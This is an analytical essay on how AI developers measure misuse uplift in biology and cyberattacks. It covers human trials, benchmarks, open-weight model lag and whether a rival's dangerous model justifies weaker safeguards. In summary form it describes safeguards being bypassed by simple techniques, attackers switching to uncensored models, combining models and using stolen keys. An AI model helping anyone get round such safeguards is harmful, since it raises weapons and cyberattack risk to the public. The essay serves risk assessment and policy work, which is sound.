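The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public one in a physical laboratory. Its 153 novices attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They worked alone and were given objectives but no protocols, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

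The control arm could use search engines, YouTube, Wikipedia, online textbooks and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked chatbots, AI search summaries, email and messaging. The models in the other arm came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Completion rates for the core sequence were 5.2 percent with models and 6.6 percent without, a ratio of 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). A rough calculation from the same counts gives a range from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. That range is too wide to show whether the models raised the completion rate by more than the 2 points allowed in the earlier examples.

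The trial was so imprecise partly because the tasks were harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the success rate they saw in the control arm, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results suggest modest help. About 69 percent of the arm with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the control arm, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80 percent compared with 63 percent) and statistically significant, but this comparison leaves out people who gave up. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the arm with models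 got that far. Counting steps makes a trial more sensitive, but an attacker who completes more steps may still fail to make a weapon.

### Trials with written plans

Written plans are quicker to test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group, which had basic internet resources, scored 25 percent on average, while the group that also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 percent. Anthropic gave the ratio as 2.53. All participants still made critical errors. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, listed no such trial at the other six.

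Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at a ratio of 2.8 or less, and significantly higher at a ratio of 5 or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. With the control arm at 25 percent, even a perfect score would have given a ratio of 4 and a difference of 0.75. If raw uplift means the difference in scores, no model could have reached either upper limit in that trial. Opus 4 was below the lower limit, but so close that Anthropic could not rule out needing stronger safeguards and added them as a precaution.

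A moving baseline would have lowered the highest possible uplift ratio further. If a later trial gave Opus 4 to the control arm and that arm again scored 63 percent, the ratio could not exceed about 1.6, so every later model would count as acceptable under the 2.8 limit.

Scores in real control arms have also risen, although for a different reason. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a trial in which PhD-level biologists used Claude Opus 4.5 to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. They scored 0.668 out of 1 on average, a third higher than the 0.498 averaged by people who used Opus 4 in an earlier trial. But the ratio of the Claude users' average to the control arm's rose only from 1.82 to 1.97, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as an important signal.

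The ratio rose so little because the control arm had also improved. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, and judging from the published figures, the control score rose from about 0.27 to 0.34. The difference between the arms grew from about 22 points to 33, a much larger change than the one in the ratio. Anthropic was right to compare each model with the control arm from its own trial, since the extra days probably also helped the participants who used the model. But better search tools could also raise a control arm's score, keeping the ratio low while the model became more useful.

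In April 2026, Anthropic published a trial that directly compared a new model with an older one. PhD-level biologists wrote a virus protocol using either the internet alone, Claude Opus 4.6, or the newer Claude Mythos Preview, and graders checked for 18 possible critical failures. Protocols averaged 4.3 failures with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group, though no participant produced a complete protocol.

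This design measures how much a model helps beyond both the internet and an earlier model. The arms had only 6, 10 and 12 people, though. Both models also came from the same company, so the trial could not measure how much Mythos Preview helps beyond rivals' models. In a separate trial, people using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people using Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group had four days rather than three, so the difference may reflect the schedule or the participants more than the models.

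### What benchmarks can show

Testers more often give models a benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks that the model works through alone. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives recent benchmark results for a model that OpenAI released to a limited set of trusted organisations in June 2026. With OpenAI's biology filters switched off, the model set records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge benchmarks and beat every human expert on all four. On a test of niche facts that only a handful of specialists know, it scored 68 percent, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

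Scores like these suit a moving baseline because testers can put the same questions to each new model without recruiting participants. They can show which model is ahead and whether the gap is growing, but they measure capability rather than uplift. A nine-point lead on specialist questions might not help a novice who doesn't know what to ask, but it might make the difference for an expert stuck on that kind of problem.

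SecureBio employees with expertise in biology also worked with the model and reported that it gave "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. This was their professional judgement, made without a control group. It is useful evidence that the model helps experts, but it cannot show that the model helps them more than a rival's model would.

Benchmarks can also become too easy. Anthropic left several biology tests out of the Mythos Preview card because Opus 4.5 had already saturated them. If two models score near the maximum, they look equal even if one is much more helpful. A marginal comparison based on such a test could therefore miss added uplift.

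*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, argues that existing evaluations make AI-assisted weapons development plausible but are not strong evidence that amateurs could do it. Sceptics point to physical obstacles that question-and-answer tests leave out, and Epoch AI thinks answering these sceptics will likely require studies of people doing physical tasks. In cybersecurity, a model can attack a simulated network by itself, so testers can observe more of the outcome without human participants.

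Vaccaro and colleagues propose using the results of a few expensive trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores relate to changes in uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Researchers would run another trial only as a spot check or when the prediction was worrying. This could make it affordable to keep measuring uplift as the baseline moves, but it would require many comparable trials, and predictions in this field have a poor record so far. For the trial by Hong and colleagues, experts and skilled forecasters expected 27 percent of participants given models to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual rate.

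### Choosing the control arm

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the company uses the internet as the control because a model should be compared with the most easily accessible alternative. In 2023 that alternative was usually a search engine, but now it is often another chatbot. The same principle therefore supports a moving baseline and makes a control arm without AI unrealistic.

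A control arm without AI still comes close to a fixed-date baseline, such as the 2023 tools that Anthropic uses. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results of its trial of 153 novices as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 for comparison with later results. With a snapshot, researchers don't have to recreate old conditions every year. But later participants may differ from earlier ones, and even a small change in the rules can affect the results, as the extra days in the Opus 4.5 trial suggest.

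Researchers who give the control arm AI must choose which AI to provide, such as a free chatbot with its filters on, several paid ones, or an open-weight model retrained to stop refusing. They must also decide whether to assign the best alternative or let participants find it. Some participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues hardly used the models, and heavier users did no better at growing cells, so access to a good model does not guarantee good help.

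A single document can matter as much as a model. On one task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those without AI scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.53 for those with it. The researchers suspect that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI might have helped. (They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, so the result is less reliable than the others.)

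#### Results that go out of date

Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, and the researchers made both available to participants. The results therefore apply to a changing set of models rather than to any one of them.

Delay causes the most trouble for a marginal threshold, because researchers would have to run the control arm again whenever someone released a better alternative, even if they had learned nothing new about the model being tested.

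#### A trial for every kind of threshold

A four-arm trial could produce the figures for all three tests. The success rates below are invented and follow the earlier example of model A.

| Arm | Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | The tools of the reference year, or the closest reconstruction | 2% |
| New model | Ordinary tools plus the new model, with no other AI | 5% |
| Current alternatives | Ordinary tools plus the best other models an attacker could use | 6% |
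| Everything | The current alternatives plus the new model | 7% |

The absolute result is the new model's 5 percent, the fixed-date result is its 3-point increase over the old tools, and the marginal result is the 1 point it adds to the current alternatives. Without the fourth arm, researchers would compare the new model's 5 percent with the alternatives' 6 percent and conclude that the new model adds nothing, missing the benefit of using several models together. The overall chance of success in the fourth arm is 7 percent, which exceeds the 6 percent cap in the earlier example, although the new model alone does not.

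The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. Suppose the success rate in the control arm is 6.6 percent, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 50 people per arm for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 27 percent, but about 2,750 per arm for the same chance of detecting a rise to 8.6 percent. Four arms of that larger size would require 11,000 people. Trials can therefore detect a large effect of AI as a whole, but detecting the few percentage points that might separate two rival models would be difficult.

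Small trials also favour a developer that wants to show its model adds nothing, because they often find no significant difference even when one exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers set the largest acceptable effect in advance and must show that the true effect is probably smaller. A trial too small to show this would count as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

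#### The difficulty of absolute measurement

Supporters of a moving baseline can point out that absolute measurements also have a serious weakness. The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so 5.2 percent is not a novice's chance of making a weapon. An assessor applying an absolute threshold would have to estimate the effect of everything the trial left out. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk generally easier to measure, because comparisons can be meaningful even when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

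This advantage is limited. Suppose the missing steps would stop nine out of ten teams, with or without the new model. If 20 percent of teams succeeded in the trial with the model and 10 percent without it, the real success rates would be 2 percent and 1 percent. The ratio would still be 2, but the difference would shrink from 10 points to 1. A marginal threshold stated in percentage points therefore needs an estimate of how many teams the missing steps would stop, just as an absolute threshold does. Ratios avoid this problem only if the model doesn't help with the missing steps, and they still have the ceiling described earlier.

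### Comparing with a rival's model

A company deciding whether to lower its safeguards usually has no trial that includes its rival's model. Williams and colleagues divide the judgement it must make into three steps, and an error in any step could lead the company to lower its safeguards when it shouldn't.

The company must first determine whether the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold. If it overestimates the model, it may weaken its own safeguards in response to a danger that does not exist. Anthropic could not say for certain whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, even with full access to it, and would know less about another company's model. A company that tests a rival's public service may also underestimate the model, because filters can hide the model's capabilities.

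The company then has to judge whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker. It may underestimate them because it can't see some of them from outside, or because the rival gets the same protection by a different method. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to evaluate even their own safeguards.

Outside testers can help with part of this. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that it refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best-performing models refused more than 90 percent. OpenAI had so far offered the model only to trusted organisations. A refusal rate does not reflect that restriction, so a rival might wrongly take the result as proof of weak protection.

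The third step is to show that lowering the safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. To do this, the company needs to define "meaningfully" and predict how attackers will behave. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions: attackers know about the rival's dangerous model, can easily switch to it, and would gain nothing from using both models. If one of these conditions fails, the company could increase the risk even if it is right about the rival's capability and safeguards.

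Errors compound across the three steps. If a company had an 80 percent chance of getting each step right, and the steps were independent, it would get all three right only about half the time. The errors may also be biased, because a company under competitive pressure has a reason to overrate its rivals' capabilities and underrate their safeguards. Comparisons with open-weight models, such as the one OpenAI made for gpt-oss, avoid much of the difficulty in the first two steps.

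### What would settle the dispute

Experiments could resolve some of this disagreement. A government institute could run the four-arm trial on several generations of models, using a harmless task that enough participants can complete, and check whether benchmark scores had predicted the differences between the arms. A fair test would use models that the researchers had not used to develop the prediction method. If the prediction errors were no larger than the increase that a marginal threshold permits, assessors could track a moving baseline with benchmarks and occasional trials. If the errors were larger, the threshold would be unworkable for closely matched models, even if the case for comparing with available models were sound.

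A cheaper experiment would test whether assessors agree. Several independent teams could apply the same rule to the same two models, each deciding whether one model's uplift over the other exceeds what the rule permits. If the teams often disagreed, a developer could get the answer it wanted by choosing its assessor. The teams should also apply an absolute threshold to both models, because disagreement about the marginal threshold is a reason to prefer an absolute one only if assessors agree more often when they apply the absolute one.

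For closed models, the companies would have to give a shared tester access to versions without filters, along with confidential details of their safeguards. Each company could record its estimate of its rivals' capabilities and safeguards before seeing the tester's results. If the estimates were usually close to the results, a competitor clause could reasonably rely on a company's own judgement. If companies consistently overrated their rivals' capabilities or underrated their rivals' safeguards, the shared tester should decide whether the clause's conditions are met.

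## How quickly open-weight models catch up

Even an accurate comparison between models goes out of date. Open-weight models matter most to this problem because they raise the baseline permanently. If they match closed models within a few months, a company that withholds a dangerous closed model delays attackers by only those months. Supporters of an absolute threshold can reply that even a short delay is valuable, and that the baseline rises only when particular developers decide to publish their models.

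### The British measurements

The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave both kinds of model 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest 8 would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

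GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The institute also had models attack simulated company networks without human help. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best hacking models even when it was released. The institute's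 headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2's result, but V4-Pro must have been further behind on this test.

Clark, in *Import AI 465*, sees the larger lag on long attacks as a sign that open-weight models generalise less well than their scores suggest. He co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it used only a few networks. It also could not tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or could not carry out a long plan.

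The open-weight models were much cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Low prices can partly make up for a low success rate, because an attacker can afford more attempts. If a model succeeds 10 percent of the time, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. Real defenders might well notice, but the simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

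UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to get the best from them. It warns against applying its figures beyond cyber capabilities. It does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that brought some of the largest advances it had seen in April 2026.

### Why a short lag can hide a wide gap

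Later in July, the institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI was about to release with open weights. The results in the table come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the leaders' ExploitBench score, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

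| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser and gives credit for each stage on the way to a working attack. K3 never reached the last stage, full code execution, which lets attackers run any program on the target. On the simulated network, K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

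The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The table therefore compares what the models can do, and the gap in what an attacker could get from the public versions is probably smaller.

These results are compatible with a lag of only 4 to 7 months, because the lag can shrink while the capability gap grows. Suppose the best closed model scores 20 on some test in January and its successor scores 30 in September, when an open-weight model first reaches 20. The lag is eight months and the gap is 10 points. The next year, closed models score 40 in February and 80 in April, and an open-weight model reaches 40 in June. The lag has halved to four months, but the gap has grown to 40 points. Something similar happened in 2026, when GLM-5.2 matched the closed models from February but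 those from April were already well ahead.

For steady progress there is a simple formula. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every *T* months, and open-weight models are *L* months behind, closed models can complete tasks

2^(*L* ÷ *T*)

times as long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which gives a ratio of 1.74. If closed models instead doubled every three months, a shorter lag of four months would give a ratio of about 2.5.

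A marginal threshold depends on the capability gap, which determines how much a new closed model adds today. The time lag affects how long it will keep adding that much. Published lags cover only the capability levels that open-weight models have already reached, so they leave out any large advance that those models have not yet matched.

### The position in December 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, far above K3's result a month earlier. On CyberGym, which also involves software flaws, it scored 84.5 percent, narrowly beating Anthropic's Mythos 5. In October the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*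 (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, but still behind the leading models.

GLM-5.3 could appear level with the leading models or well behind them, depending on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to the public ones, as Clark suspects Moonshot did with K3.

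The estimated lag also depends on the date it is counted from. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability in October, slightly below GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April. The leading closed models scored 171. Epoch AI gives the lag as 6 to 7 months, counting back from October, but counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August would give only 4 to 5 months. UK AISI's study counted from release dates, so Epoch AI's figure doesn't show that open-weight models had fallen further behind since that study.

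*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag both ways for general capability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. It scored 337, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model, and then it drops.

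The table includes two further estimates of general capability, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) and Epoch AI.

| Source | Capability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months at release |
| UK AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months at release |
| Mantell and Stewart | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months in October |
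| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months at release |
| Epoch AI | General | The best at each date since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on December 3 |

General capability predicts weapons uplift poorly. By Raschka's measure, K3 was only 95 days behind at its release, yet it could not complete a single ExploitBench attack. His figures also don't show the lag declining steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December 2026.

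### Holding the baseline down

Moonshot deliberately limited how much K3.1 Pro would raise the baseline. The model is K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during this training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related material at two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

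Moonshot then compared versions on an in-house test that requires working attacks on recently disclosed flaws, for example in Linux. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a version trained with the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and K3 33.3 percent. The removal prevented about a sixth of the increase over K3. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from general coding skill, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse for programmers.

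Even this small reduction may have mattered. By Moonshot's count, V4.1-Flash, a rival open model from DeepSeek, solved 85.7 percent of the same tasks. Without the reduction, K3.1 Pro would have raised the best open-weight score on this test by almost 5 points, but the released version did not raise it at all. Still, one careful developer can do little alone, because Moonshot's restraint stops mattering once another developer publishes a stronger model.

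Users may also be able to train the missing skills back in. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro solved nearly three times as many tasks as K3, which shows how much a model can gain from further training. Anyone can download K3's weights, so a skilled group could train it to score above its original 33.3 percent. They would need a lot of computing power and suitable training material, which most attackers lack.

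Moonshot says it aims to keep open weights from extending the absolute frontier of cyber capability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This kind of rule keeps open models behind closed ones but doesn't limit how capable they can become. If closed models keep improving, the baseline can follow three months later. Z.ai used a much shorter delay. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it published the model's weights only after two weeks of safety testing with vetted partners.

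Developers of closed models may also affect how quickly open-weight models catch up. The US government has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models, a method called distillation. The Decoder suggests this could explain why K3 was strong in general but weak at hacking, because Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced attacks and so keep them out of the training data. If so, filters on closed models also slow the rise of the open-weight baseline. Any such delay was probably brief, given the scores of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro.

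Governments could require restraint from all the developers they regulate, but The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models has so far left out open ones. One country could not keep the baseline low for long anyway. On Raschka's general measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro in December. Without Chinese models, the baseline would have been roughly six months behind the closed leaders instead of three.

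### Thinner evidence in biology

There is less public data on the lag in biology than in cybersecurity. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers biology in detail and finds that the best models give far better advice than human experts on fixing failed experiments. But its estimate that open models are four to eight months behind is based on external data about general capability.

The 2025 comparison of the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, gives a rough estimate of the lag for one open-weight model. Its lag was about four months on the biology tests where it matched o3 and longer on those where it trailed. These results are more than a year old.

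The cyber figures may not apply to biology. A model can practise hacking on real software and check immediately whether an attack works, whereas biology often requires slow laboratory experiments. Open-weight models could therefore lag further behind in practical help with experiments than in textbook knowledge. An institute could measure this by giving the same private biology tests to each new open-weight and closed model, as UK AISI did with its 70 hacking tasks.

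### Time to prepare

UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have anything similar without safeguards. Anthropic tried to use the lag this way in April 2026, when it gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded in September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had reached the public. Using simple techniques, the researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI's index also places GLM-5.3 fairly close to Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had about five months before similar models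 became public.

Five months may be enough time to find a software flaw but not to write a fix, publish it and get it to every user. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. About $1,000 of computing was enough for an attack. A published fix can therefore help attackers if it reaches users slowly.

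A critic quoted by The Next Web points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. But defenders also benefit from open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it in 2026.

The value of a delay depends on how many attacks people attempt in the meantime. In the earlier example, 20 teams try to make a biological weapon over ten years, or one every six months. If a model adds 4 percentage points to each team's chance of success, delaying it by six months prevents 0.04 successful attacks on average. If each successful attack would kill 100,000 people, the delay saves an average of 4,000 lives. Criminals attempt cyberattacks far more often, so the same delay could prevent many more of them, though each is usually much less deadly.

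### How long a marginal finding stays true

A finding that a closed model adds too much to the baseline usually stops being true before open-weight models fully catch up. Suppose a closed model gives a team a 12 percent chance of success, the best open-weight model gives 6 percent, and the marginal test permits an increase of 2 points. If open-weight models improve by 1 point a month, the closed model passes the test after four months, when the baseline reaches 10 percent, and open-weight models match it after six. A developer that reassessed its model every six months could therefore rely on an outdated finding for two months.

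Progress is less regular than this, and a single release can suddenly make a finding out of date. The largest laboratory trial with novices took six months to reach publication, roughly as long as the measured lags of open-weight models on cyberattacks.

A marginal finding that justifies restricting a model tends to become outdated within months, as open-weight models catch up. A finding that a model adds nothing to what open-weight models offer, which would justify releasing it, usually lasts much longer and can hold for years, because the capabilities of open-weight models don't decline. New tools or retraining could still overturn it.

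## Whether one dangerous model makes the next one harmless

Suppose an assessor correctly finds that a new model adds nothing to what open-weight models already offer. To conclude that releasing it is harmless, the assessor also needs an argument about how attackers behave:

1. A model of equal danger is already available.
2. Anyone who would misuse the new model would otherwise misuse the existing one, just as successfully.
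3. The new model therefore adds no harm.

The case for a moving baseline relies on this substitution argument, and so do the exceptions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Capability tests can help establish the argument's first step, but the second is a prediction about how people will behave.

Tom Uren applied the argument to Claude Mythos in June 2026, in Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He accepted that attackers could not yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a fully automated campaign, although researchers were getting better at finding software flaws with such models. An expert can therefore use an existing model as an adequate substitute for a newer one, but a novice, who needs the model to do more of the work, cannot.

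### Knowing, switching and combining

The second step depends on the three conditions described earlier. Williams and colleagues question whether attackers would know about the existing model and could easily switch to it, and they think using both models would probably give attackers some extra benefit.

Developers don't always publish how useful their models are for making weapons, so an attacker may not know which model is most useful and may just use a famous one. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550 percent more often than any other model, according to Transmit Security, another security company. This suggests that criminals' attention is very uneven, though people may discuss one model and use another.

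Suppose 20 teams want to make a weapon. Ordinary tools give each team a 2 percent chance of success. An obscure open-weight model raises that to 6 percent, but only five teams know about it and use it, so the expected number of successes is 0.6. Then a famous model of the same strength comes out, and 15 teams now use one model or the other. The expected number of successes rises to 1.0, even though the new model's measured uplift over the best available one is zero.

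Switching can be expensive, especially from a closed model to an open-weight one that the attacker has to run. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes hackers who wanted to run their own models so they could avoid moderation and account bans. Cost estimates ranged from $5,000 to $50,000, and one seller of hacking tools called local models "more of a burden than something productive". Commercial models were still more productive, even for openly malicious users. Some of the hackers were also using open-weight models from 2023, long after much better ones had come out, so they may not have known about the best alternatives.

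These obstacles may be shrinking. The discussions predate the release of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and attackers can rent access to an open-weight model from a hosting company instead of buying hardware. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers the first half of 2026, describes access to open-source AI as "commoditized" among criminals. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that Cisco researchers saw one attacker give up on a censored model and switch, without apparent difficulty, to an uncensored version, which completed the task.

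Attackers can also use models together. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that a combination of models can enable much more misuse than any one of them alone, even when each is safe. Two models with the same overall score may have different strengths, so the second can still help an attacker who already has the first. In at least one real case, described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a hacktivist's AI agents vetted findings from different models.

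### More attempts at the same success rate

The formula given earlier for deciding whether a restriction is worthwhile assumes that *N*, the number of teams that try, is the same whether or not the model is released. But a release can also increase *N*. Suppose 20 teams already use a model that gives each a 6 percent chance, so the expected number of successes is 1.2. A second model of equal strength then gets much more publicity, which leads another 20 teams to try. The expected number of successes doubles to 40 × 0.06 = 2.4, even though the original 20 teams have no better chance than before.

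Nobody knows how much publicity a model would need to have this effect. Very few people want to build a biological weapon, and most of them may already know that AI could help. In cybercrime, the same attackers can make more attempts. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike studied four hacking groups and concluded that the main barrier to scaling up an AI-run campaign was the budget for using the models, rather than the difficulty of the engineering. If each attempt costs $50, a group with $1,000 can make 20 attempts, and a new model that is equally capable but half the price would allow 40.

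A marginal test that compares success rates per attempt misses both effects. An assessor could correct for them by estimating how many people would use the new model and what it would cost them, but these estimates would be much less certain than a test score.

### Closed and open-weight substitutes

The argument is strongest when both models have open weights, and weakest when the existing model is closed and the new one is open-weight.

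Suppose 20 teams each have a 2 percent chance of success without a model's help and a 6 percent chance with free use of either a closed model or an open-weight one. If only the closed model is available and its developer bans half of the teams before they get much help, those ten are back at 2 percent, and the expected number of successes is 0.8. Releasing the open-weight model raises that number to 1.2, because its developer can't ban anyone from using it. An assessor who tested both models with their filters off would find no difference.

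Monitoring is slower in practice than in this example. Anthropic banned accounts in the cases it describes, but the hacktivist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys, credentials that let software use a customer's account. Stolen keys also make an attacker's activity look like the customer's.

In the same report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable and most heavily guarded models. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. One Russian-speaking attacker tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. This attacker evidently thought the unreleased model would be better than those already available. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects, and key theft is weaker evidence of a preference for Claude, because thieves can also resell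 keys or use them to avoid paying for computing.

### The least careful developer

The substitution argument can also change how developers behave. Williams and colleagues warn that if each company may lower its safeguards to match its rivals', the least responsible developer in effect sets the standard for the industry. By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks, and at least six of them referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. One careless release could therefore give several companies a reason to relax their safeguards at the same time.

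Standards could also slip gradually, since small cuts in safeguards add up, as in the example of five releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents in aviation. But AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept, so no one may be responsible for the combined risk.

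Companies also have reasons not to join such a race. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that a company with strong safeguards is better prepared for future regulation. A company that adopts a safeguard and later weakens it would also struggle to persuade a court that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

There is little public evidence of a race so far. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed the sentence that made its adoption of some measures depend on other companies. But it kept a provision that may allow weaker security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security.

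### When strict rules send users elsewhere

Supporters of comparing with available models can reply that a strict rule for one company may increase harm by driving its users to a less guarded model. Suppose ten teams use a closed model whose filters hold each team's chance of success to 3 percent, and ten use an unguarded open-weight model that gives each a 6 percent chance. The expected number of successes is 0.9. The closed model's developer then tightens its filters, cutting the chance to 2 percent. If nobody switches, the expected number falls to 0.8. If three teams move to the open-weight model, it rises to 0.92, slightly more than before the filters were tightened. The developer also can no longer monitor or ban the teams that left.

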